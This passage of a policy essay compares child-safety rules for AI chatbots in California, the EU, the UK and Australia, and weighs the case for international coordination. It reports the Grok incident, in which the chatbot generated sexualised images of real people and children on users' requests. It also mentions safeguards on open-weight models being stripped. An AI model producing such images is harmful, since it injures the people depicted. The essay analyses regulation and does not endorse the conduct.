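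Researchers' access to data may matter more than the report. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request data to judge whether OpenAI's protections are adequate. These researchers could, for example, ask how often a crisis detector missed conversations that clinicians would have flagged, although OpenAI might argue that conversations without a web search are out of scope.

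### The AI Act's new timetable

The DSA's strictest rules won't reach the homework company, which has far too few users, but the EU's AI Act applies to companies of any size. A law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, including the risk-management duties in Article 9:

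- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as education and employment.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The homework chatbot may never count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use in education, and the chatbot explains equations rather than scoring exams. If schools began using it to grade pupils, the company would have to manage risks throughout the product's life and test against thresholds it had set in advance. Those tests could produce good evidence, but mostly about whether the grading worked.

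Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so it won't set a limit on how many dangerous replies a system may give.

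Other parts of the Act already apply. Chatbot companies must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. These duties may give the homework company a safer model to build on, but they don't require tests of its finished product.

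### A ban that demands reliable safeguards

The strongest requirement to achieve a result is in a new part of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains that the ban covers both apps made for this purpose and systems without reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" such output. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. An ordinary image generator could therefore be illegal because its guardrails are too weak, whatever the company intended.

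It is hard to decide what "reliably" means. If a regulator accepted a failure rate below one in 10,000 abusive requests, a company would need about 30,000 independent test requests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For child abuse material, such tests might be illegal, in which case the company would have to rely on indirect checks like the ones Thorn suggests. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

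AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, argued before the ban became law that developers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The words "reasonable and adequate" leave room for that defence. But developers of open-weight models will struggle to show that their safeguards reliably prevent anything if anyone can remove them after downloading the model.

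National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). The Commission has also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. These requests cover app stores, which Thorn's framework left out.

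### The gap in UK law

The UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content with each other, but a standalone chatbot that does neither can fall outside it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) accepts that two chatbots with similar risks can have different protections. The homework company could avoid the Act by removing its web search and share button, even if its replies were no safer.

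The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives the government the power to close this gap. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use that power. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf.

Companies newly in scope would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine those that didn't up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Child abuse images and encouragement of suicide are illegal, but making a lonely teenager dependent on a chatbot usually isn't a crime. The proposals would therefore leave out such dependence, one of the main risks that Adam's Law addresses. Bringing more chatbots under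 the Act also wouldn't settle how much evidence Ofcom needs before it recommends a guardrail.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants much broader legislation. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Under its proposal, the government would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. The committee found that powerful developers can too easily pass liability to the companies that deploy their systems, and said responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

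That principle would help the homework company when the fault lies in the underlying model. It would be harder to apply when both the model's tendency to flatter and the company's own instructions contributed to a harmful reply. The committee's recommendations have no legal force unless the government acts on them.

### Australia's enforceable codes

Australia relies partly on industry codes, which trade associations draft and eSafety can enforce once it registers them. In September 2025 it registered codes that cover AI companion chatbots, among other services, and these took effect in March 2026. Companies must protect children from sexual content and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and must use age assurance where the risk is high. Fines can reach A$49.5 million.

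The codes mostly concern what a chatbot shows a child, so a friendly chatbot that never mentions a forbidden subject could comply while encouraging the child to depend on it. The amendment that Telecompaper describes would address dependence more directly, because it concerns chatbots that imitate emotional closeness. The codes also don't require a company to show that fewer children encounter harmful material after it adopts age checks. This is a serious omission, because the test accounts in ChatGPT often stayed on adult settings.

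### The laws side by side

| Law and start date | Who is covered | What must exist before release | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Companion chatbots | A suicide and self-harm protocol | People who sue over an injury | Damages, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | A safety framework and a public report on the model | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
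| California SB 1119, mostly July 2027 | Companion chatbots, with most duties only for those that admit under-18s | A child risk assessment and guardrails | Prosecutors and families; auditors for large companies | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |
| EU DSA, January 2027 for ChatGPT | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | A risk assessment, if a new function could have a critical impact | The Commission and outside auditors | 6% of global revenue |
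| EU AI Act ban, December 2026 | AI systems that can make the banned material | Safeguards that reliably prevent it | National authorities and the AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act, already in force | Chatbots with web search or sharing; others under the new proposals | A risk assessment | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Australian codes, March 2026 | AI companions and other online services | Protections suited to the service's risk | eSafety | A$49.5 million |

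### Cost, speed and innovation

Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time. White & Case also says that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work companies have to do. The European Parliament defends the changes in *AI Act* (2026), saying they make it easier to comply while keeping the Act's main provisions. There was a good case for some delay, because companies would have had to guess how to comply if the rules had been enforced without standards. But a later date won't help much if the standards are still missing when it arrives.

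Compliance costs small companies more per user. Suppose a child-safety assessment costs $50,000 and a company needs one every month for a major update. It would spend $600,000 a year, which is $6 per user for a service with 100,000 users and less than a cent per user for one with 100 million. Adam's Law allows one assessment for a group of similar chatbots and accepts assessments done for other laws, which should lower the cost. Its audit exemption also helps small companies, but a small company's chatbot can do as much harm to each user as a large one's. A short audit limited to crisis replies and sexual content would have been a better compromise.

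Assessing every major update will slow companies down, and they can also object to that, but an update can weaken protections, as Nepal and colleagues found with crisis referrals. A company that keeps a fixed set of test conversations can rerun most of them automatically and save its clinicians' time for the replies that changed.

Another objection is that strict rules would keep young people from using AI at all. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he wrote that he wanted to protect children in a way that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

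He had a point, because no number of clean tests can show that a general chatbot is incapable of a bad reply. A strict reading of AB 1064 would therefore have required proof that no company could supply. SB 1119 went to the other extreme, calling for "reasonable measures" without specifying how well they must work. The approach that Amer and colleagues recommend, setting a tolerated failure rate for a stated use, falls between the two. The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1119 by 39 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), so there may be enough support for a stricter test.

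The broadest objection is that regulation holds back economic growth. The Joint Committee on Human Rights replied that its proposals need not compromise growth "where it can be done safely", and quoted a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." This reply is more a statement of priorities than evidence about economic cost. To know whether a safety requirement slows innovation, a government would have to measure that too, for example by tracking how many small companies leave the market after Adam's Law takes effect.

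### Process, guardrail or result?

| Law | Process | Named guardrail | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Reports on crisis referrals | Suicide protocol and disclosure that the chatbot is AI | None |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | None | None |
| California SB 1119 | Risk assessments and audits | Time limits, memory and notifications off, crisis help | Families can find and use the safety features |
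| EU DSA | Risk assessments, audits and researchers' access to data | None specific to chatbots | Measures must be effective, but no measure of success is set |
| EU AI Act ban | None in particular | The company's choice | Safeguards must reliably prevent the banned material |
| EU AI Act high-risk rules | Risk management throughout the product's life | Human oversight and record-keeping | Tests must meet thresholds that the provider sets |
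| UK Online Safety Act | Risk assessments | Measures in Ofcom's codes, or alternatives | None |
| Australian codes | Assessment of the service's risk | Age assurance and limits on content | None |

A company could therefore comply with every law that applies to its chatbot without knowing whether students see fewer dangerous replies. California could change this without rewriting Adam's Law. The risk assessment must already summarise test results, so the state could ask companies to include the numbers of independent conversations and failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate. Once several companies had reported these figures in the same form, legislators could use them to choose a pass mark.

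Test results would still describe the product before release. To learn how a guardrail affects users after release, regulators need to compare users who have it with users who don't, and none of these laws clearly requires a company to run that comparison. The DSA offers the best chance of getting this evidence, because it lets approved researchers request data on whether protections are adequate. If OpenAI introduced a new crisis reply in stages, these researchers could request the results for users who had it and users who didn't yet.

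## How far does safety by design depend on coordinated international law?

A company can launch the homework chatbot in Dublin, Delhi and Los Angeles on the same day, but each regulator's power mostly stops at its own border. Some people conclude that safety by design can't succeed without coordinated international law. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI models and products cross borders easily.
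2. If one country sets strict rules, companies can move away or withhold their products.
3. Companies that pay for safety lose business to careless competitors.
4. Victims often need a remedy from someone in another country.

Each premise is partly true, but how far it holds depends on the guardrail. The sexualised images that people made with Grok in early 2026 provide the best test so far, because regulators in Europe, Asia and North America all responded to the same fault in the same product within weeks.

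### What regulators did about Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these images showed people who appeared to be women.

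Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that users made and spread at least 23,000 child abuse images. That number is an estimate, not a minimum, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated it from a sample.

Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes early steps in India, France, Indonesia and Malaysia. Malaysia's restriction was taking effect on 12 January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). The table lists these steps alongside those of other regulators.

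| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Power | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | India's government | Rules for online platforms | Formal notice to X |
| Early January | French prosecutors | Criminal law | Criminal investigation |
| 5 January | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Demand for an explanation by 9 January |
| By 12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Power to block online services | Nationwide restrictions on Grok |
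| 12 January | Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | State law | Investigation of xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Formal investigation of X |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | Investigation of X and xAI |

X quickly changed the product, and by 15 January it had told Ofcom (2026) that it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X limited image creation and editing through the account to paying subscribers. X also announced geoblocking, which would disable the creation of intimate images for users in places where such images are illegal.

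All this happened within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, without a treaty and before any investigation had produced a finding. So many governments were pressuring X at once that nobody can say whose pressure was decisive.

The changes were incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after users said the subjects had not consented.

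The legal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no findings by mid-October, nine months after it began. Ofcom discovered that some accounts could be used to view pornography on X without proof of age, and X fixed the fault at once. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the child-safety part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. The European Commission's case was also undecided in early December.

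Much of the problem was domestic. Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app because the UK's Online Safety Act has a gap in its coverage of standalone chatbots. An international agreement wouldn't have closed that gap unless the UK had also changed its law.

The EU already had a suitable rule. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act required X to assess and reduce the risks of its services, as Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. But according to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is one person for every 28 to 42 million of its estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

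International politics does affect enforcement. Vergnolle says that the US administration is pressing the EU to scale back its use of the Act. A treaty might protect regulators from such pressure, but only if the government exerting the pressure joined it.

### One model for every country

In February 2026, executives from Microsoft and Meta told UK parliamentarians how different national rules affect them. Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether they end up following the strictest rules everywhere (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript).

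Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, said the company does not build separate AI models for the UK, France and the US. Meta therefore needs a consistent approach to its models, though it can vary its services. It built a tool that lets people in the UK and some other places see the data it holds about them, as the law there requires, and then offered the tool worldwide. But it doesn't apply the EU's disclosure formalities to British users.

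Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme, was less worried about the cost of conflicting rules to Microsoft ("we are big companies; we will figure it out") than about governments failing to address the underlying risks. Badanes answered "Absolutely" when asked whether the companies would welcome more harmonised global standards. Sherman said consistency makes Meta's work easier, but spoke mainly about summits and informal collaboration. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* notes that Sherman did not call for binding global treaties.

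Both companies have a commercial interest in having fewer sets of rules to follow, and their support may depend on what the rules require. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was an attempt at a common standard.

Sherman's point about having a single model is a reason for coordination, because a company can't satisfy two countries that demand contradictory changes to the same training data. But a single model also means that one large market can set the rule for others. If only the EU required developers to remove certain material before training, they might still use the same model everywhere, because training a second one could cost more than removing the material once. Users in Kenya and Brazil would then get the protection too.

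Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. It depends partly on the size of the market and on whether a company can cheaply make different versions of its product for different countries. Making separate versions of a trained model is expensive, but a filter, an age setting or a time limit is easy to switch on in one country and off in another, as with X's geoblocking. When it announced its investigation into X, Ofcom pointed out that platforms can protect people in the UK without changing what users elsewhere see (reprinted in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*).

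Geoblocking respects other countries' choices about speech, but it works badly for fake nudes because it depends on where the user is, and the victim may be somewhere else. If a British student's photograph is on a public profile, someone in a country without the block can still ask Grok to undress the student. Blocking the request everywhere would protect the student, and X could do that without any change in the law.

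The large market that matters may also be where the developer is based. California's attorney general could investigate xAI directly, while Ofcom was limited to X. Other countries therefore have a stake in the American dispute over whether states may regulate AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them, but not those on child safety. If federal action weakened California's rules, users abroad could lose protections that their own governments never had to negotiate.

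### Would companies leave?

Companies do sometimes withdraw a product in response to a regulator, but the withdrawal may not last. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check at sign-up and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. One national regulator had changed the product, including for some users outside Italy.

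A small country has less leverage. Suppose a guardrail costs $2 million a year to run, however many people use it, and a company earns $5 a year from each user. A country with 300,000 users brings in $1.5 million a year, so the company would save money by leaving. If four such countries adopt the same rule, they bring in $6 million and the company has a reason to stay. If each adopts a different rule that costs $2 million a year to follow, the company would save money by leaving all four.

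Coordination therefore helps small countries most, and they don't need the whole world to agree. A few neighbours with identical rules may be enough.

### Do careless companies win?

A national law can protect careful companies from being undercut, because it usually applies to everyone who offers a product in that country. Kitson (2026) notes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the EU's new ban makes adequate safeguards a condition of entering the EU market, so an American image generator must meet the same standard as a French one.

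Legal requirements for safety by design work only if regulators can reach careless companies. On the day the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law, so an EU authority could easily reach it.

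One day is too short to test the ban, and one closed site doesn't prove that location was the reason. But the result is a reason for concern about operators with no staff or property in Europe. Regulators can instead put pressure on app stores, search engines, payment companies and internet providers. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's payments or block it, although Ofcom (2026) says the law sets a high bar for blocking because of the effect on free expression.

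There is less evidence that careful companies lose customers. Some users move when a service becomes stricter, as the searches for pornography sites showed, but schools may prefer a supplier with better safeguards. Grok's image tools were popular enough for X to keep them as a benefit for paying subscribers, which suggests that weak guardrails can attract business, but doesn't show that companies lose business by having strong ones.

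### Getting a remedy from abroad

If a classmate uses a foreign app to make a fake nude of the 15-year-old from the homework example, the police may not need help from abroad to deal with the classmate. In the UK it has long been a crime to make, possess or share a sexual image of a child, even an artificial one. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one.

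Removing copies of an intimate image doesn't always require foreign law. Report Remove, a UK service for under-18s, and StopNCII, a similar service for adults, create a digital fingerprint of the image. Participating platforms can use it to find and remove matching copies, wherever the victim lives. These services can't remove copies from sites that refuse to take part, or stop someone from making a new image.

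The case for coordinated international law is strongest when the offender or the company is abroad and won't cooperate. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer its information requests. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a US court. A British victim who wins damages from a company with no British assets could face the same difficulty, because a foreign court would have to enforce the judgment before the victim could collect the money.

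### Which agreements bind anyone?

The strongest international rules are older than generative AI. A UN protocol from 2000 on the sexual exploitation of children requires its members, including the US, to criminalize producing or distributing child abuse material. It covers representations of a child "by whatever means", which seems broad enough to include AI-generated images of a real child. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), which has about 80 members, covers realistic fake images of children, although members may opt out of that part. It also requires members to help one another obtain electronic evidence. Both treaties are about punishing offenders and don't require developers to build guardrails.

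The first treaty written for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Countries that join must make sure AI systems are assessed for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that those risks are reduced. They must also give people ways to complain and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

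The convention has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and countries don't have to apply it to national security. Each country can either apply the convention's main duties directly to private companies or choose "other appropriate measures" for them.

Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the choices made so far about private companies. Norway will apply the convention's duties to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little for a company that already follows the Act. Ukraine will take other measures. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK's position on private companies was "still an open question".

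The convention doesn't bind anyone yet. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect just over three months after that. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that are. India, Indonesia and Malaysia, which acted early against Grok, haven't signed it.

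The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) is addressed directly to companies that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, including testing before release, reporting incidents and marking AI-generated content. Badanes said that Microsoft has modelled much of its work on the code. Since 2025 companies have been able to publish answers to a common OECD questionnaire, but participation is voluntary and nobody audits the answers.

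The UN's AI bodies include many more countries but have less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can summarise evidence and governments can discuss it at the Dialogue, but neither body can order a company or a country to do anything.

Regulators also work together directly. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which eSafety and Ofcom helped to found in 2022, lets its members compare methods and share information. A separate network links government institutes that test AI. Sherman told the committee that several of these institutes had used Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, to develop a shared testing method. Neither network can make rules, but a regulator can act under its own law on what it learns from a foreign colleague.

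| Instrument | What it asks for | Whom it binds now |
|---|---|---|
| UN protocol on child exploitation, 2000 | Criminal penalties for child abuse material | Countries that have joined |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Criminal penalties and help with evidence | Countries that have joined |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Risk assessment and remedies | Nobody until it takes effect |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Eleven safety actions by developers | Nobody |
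| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Evidence and discussion | Nobody |
| Regulators' and testing networks | Shared information and methods | Nobody |
| Proposed AI safety convention, 2027 | Whatever governments negotiate | Nobody |

A convention on AI safety has been proposed for 2027. In a related appeal in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country should allow. The Council of Europe's experience suggests a new treaty would be slow to help. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024 and got its first ratification 20 months later. At that pace, a treaty opened in July 2027 would get its first ratification in March 2029.

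### Why open-weight models are different

A developer in one country can publish an open-weight image model, a site in a second can host it, and a student in a third can download it. Badanes compared AI with aviation, where an aircraft can take off in one country, fly over five others and land in another under agreed safety standards. The comparison fits a hosted chatbot fairly well. It fits a downloadable model less well, because inspectors can ground an unsafe aircraft wherever it lands, but nobody can remove every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

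Suppose ten countries have companies that could train a good image model, and each country has a 90% chance of stopping its companies from releasing one that makes child abuse images. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. One country's failure can expose people in all ten if the model is open-weight, whereas a failure involving a hosted service mainly exposes people in that country.

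National action can still reduce the harm. Most teenagers who want a fake nude will look for an app rather than set up a model on their own computer, so removing apps and hosted services makes abuse less convenient. Hosting sites can also refuse to host the worst models, as Thorn recommends. Neither step does much to stop a determined offender who already has a copy of a model, and no treaty can recall the older image generators that offenders use now.

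An agreement on future models wouldn't need every country at first, because only a few have companies that release the strongest open-weight models, such as China (Moonshot), France (Mistral) and the US (Meta). These governments could agree to require developers to filter certain training data and show before release that their safeguards survive retraining. The agreement wouldn't cover models that individuals retrain at home, and it would have to expand as more countries learned to build capable models.

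No current AI instrument is well suited to coordinating international law on safety by design. China hasn't signed the Council of Europe convention and isn't in the G7, and the US has signed the convention but not ratified it. The UN includes both countries, but its AI bodies can't set rules.

Restrictions would also reduce outside scrutiny of models. Sherman described an open model as "a glass box instead of a black box" because outsiders can examine it, and the joint tests with Llama are an example of that benefit. An agreement limited to models that can produce illegal images or cause other grave, irreversible harm would preserve more of this scrutiny than a general restriction on publishing models.

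### How many countries does each guardrail need?

The table sorts guardrails by the smallest group of countries that could make them work reasonably well.

| Guardrail | Smallest useful group | Why | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals, time limits and teenage settings on a hosted chatbot | One country | The company can change them for local users | Users who hide their location or switch to another service |
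| Safety conditions for chatbots in schools | One country | The school system controls what it buys | Chatbots that students use at home |
| Training data and safe replies in a hosted model | One large market | Developers usually train one model for everyone | Developers willing to leave that market |
| Age signals from phones and app stores | One large market | Apple and Google can offer elsewhere what they build for California | Websites that ignore the signal |
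| Blocking fake nudes on a large platform | One large market, if the platform applies the block worldwide | The platform has staff, income and a reputation to protect | Users abroad, if the platform only geoblocks |
| Closing anonymous nudification sites | Many countries | Operators can move between hosts and jurisdictions | Sites in countries that won't cooperate |
| Filtering and testing open-weight models before release | Every country with a capable developer | One unsafe release is available everywhere | Models already released or retrained at home |

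Most of the homework chatbot's guardrails are near the top of the table, so its company can't reasonably use the lack of a treaty as an excuse. A government that wants crisis referrals in local languages can require them now. The case for international law is much stronger further down the table.

### Reasons not to harmonise too early

Governments often reach agreement by weakening the text. During negotiations on the Council of Europe convention, the US and some other countries resisted full coverage of private companies, and the compromise lets each country choose how to cover them. A weak common rule may be an improvement where no rule existed, but it does harm if companies treat it as the most that any country should ask for.

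Common rules also reduce the number of experiments. With so little evidence, countries could easily agree on a guardrail that doesn't work. Suppose there are five possible ways to reduce teenagers' dependence on chatbots, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of working. If every country adopts the same one, it has a 33% chance of working. If five countries each try a different one, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%, and other countries can then copy one that works.

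The benefit disappears if nobody can compare the results. One country might count harmful replies per conversation, another might count complaints, and a third might collect nothing. Governments should therefore harmonise measurements before most rules. Sherman recommended that governments and companies agree on technical ways to evaluate risks. This is a useful start, but regulators would need a say in choosing the tests. Common tests would also reduce the work for small companies, because the homework company could run one set of conversations and send the results to several regulators.

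Early harmonisation can also give powerful states control over everyone else's rules. The G7 has no African or Latin American member, and a chatbot could pass a standard tested mainly in English but be unsafe in Somali or Hindi. Narayan compared the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, which about 250 people attended, with the 2026 summit in India, which 250,000 attended, and said the discussion had moved towards present harms such as those to children. Wider attendance is welcome, but it doesn't give a small country a vote on the standard. A broad treaty could also help repressive governments if it let them treat information about sexuality or political protest as a harm that every chatbot must block.

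These objections are weakest for child sexual abuse imagery, because most countries have already agreed to punish it and a released model can't be recalled. Governments have little to gain from letting some developers try weaker safeguards against it. They can learn much more from trying different time limits, parental alerts and age checks, as long as they measure the effects in the same way.
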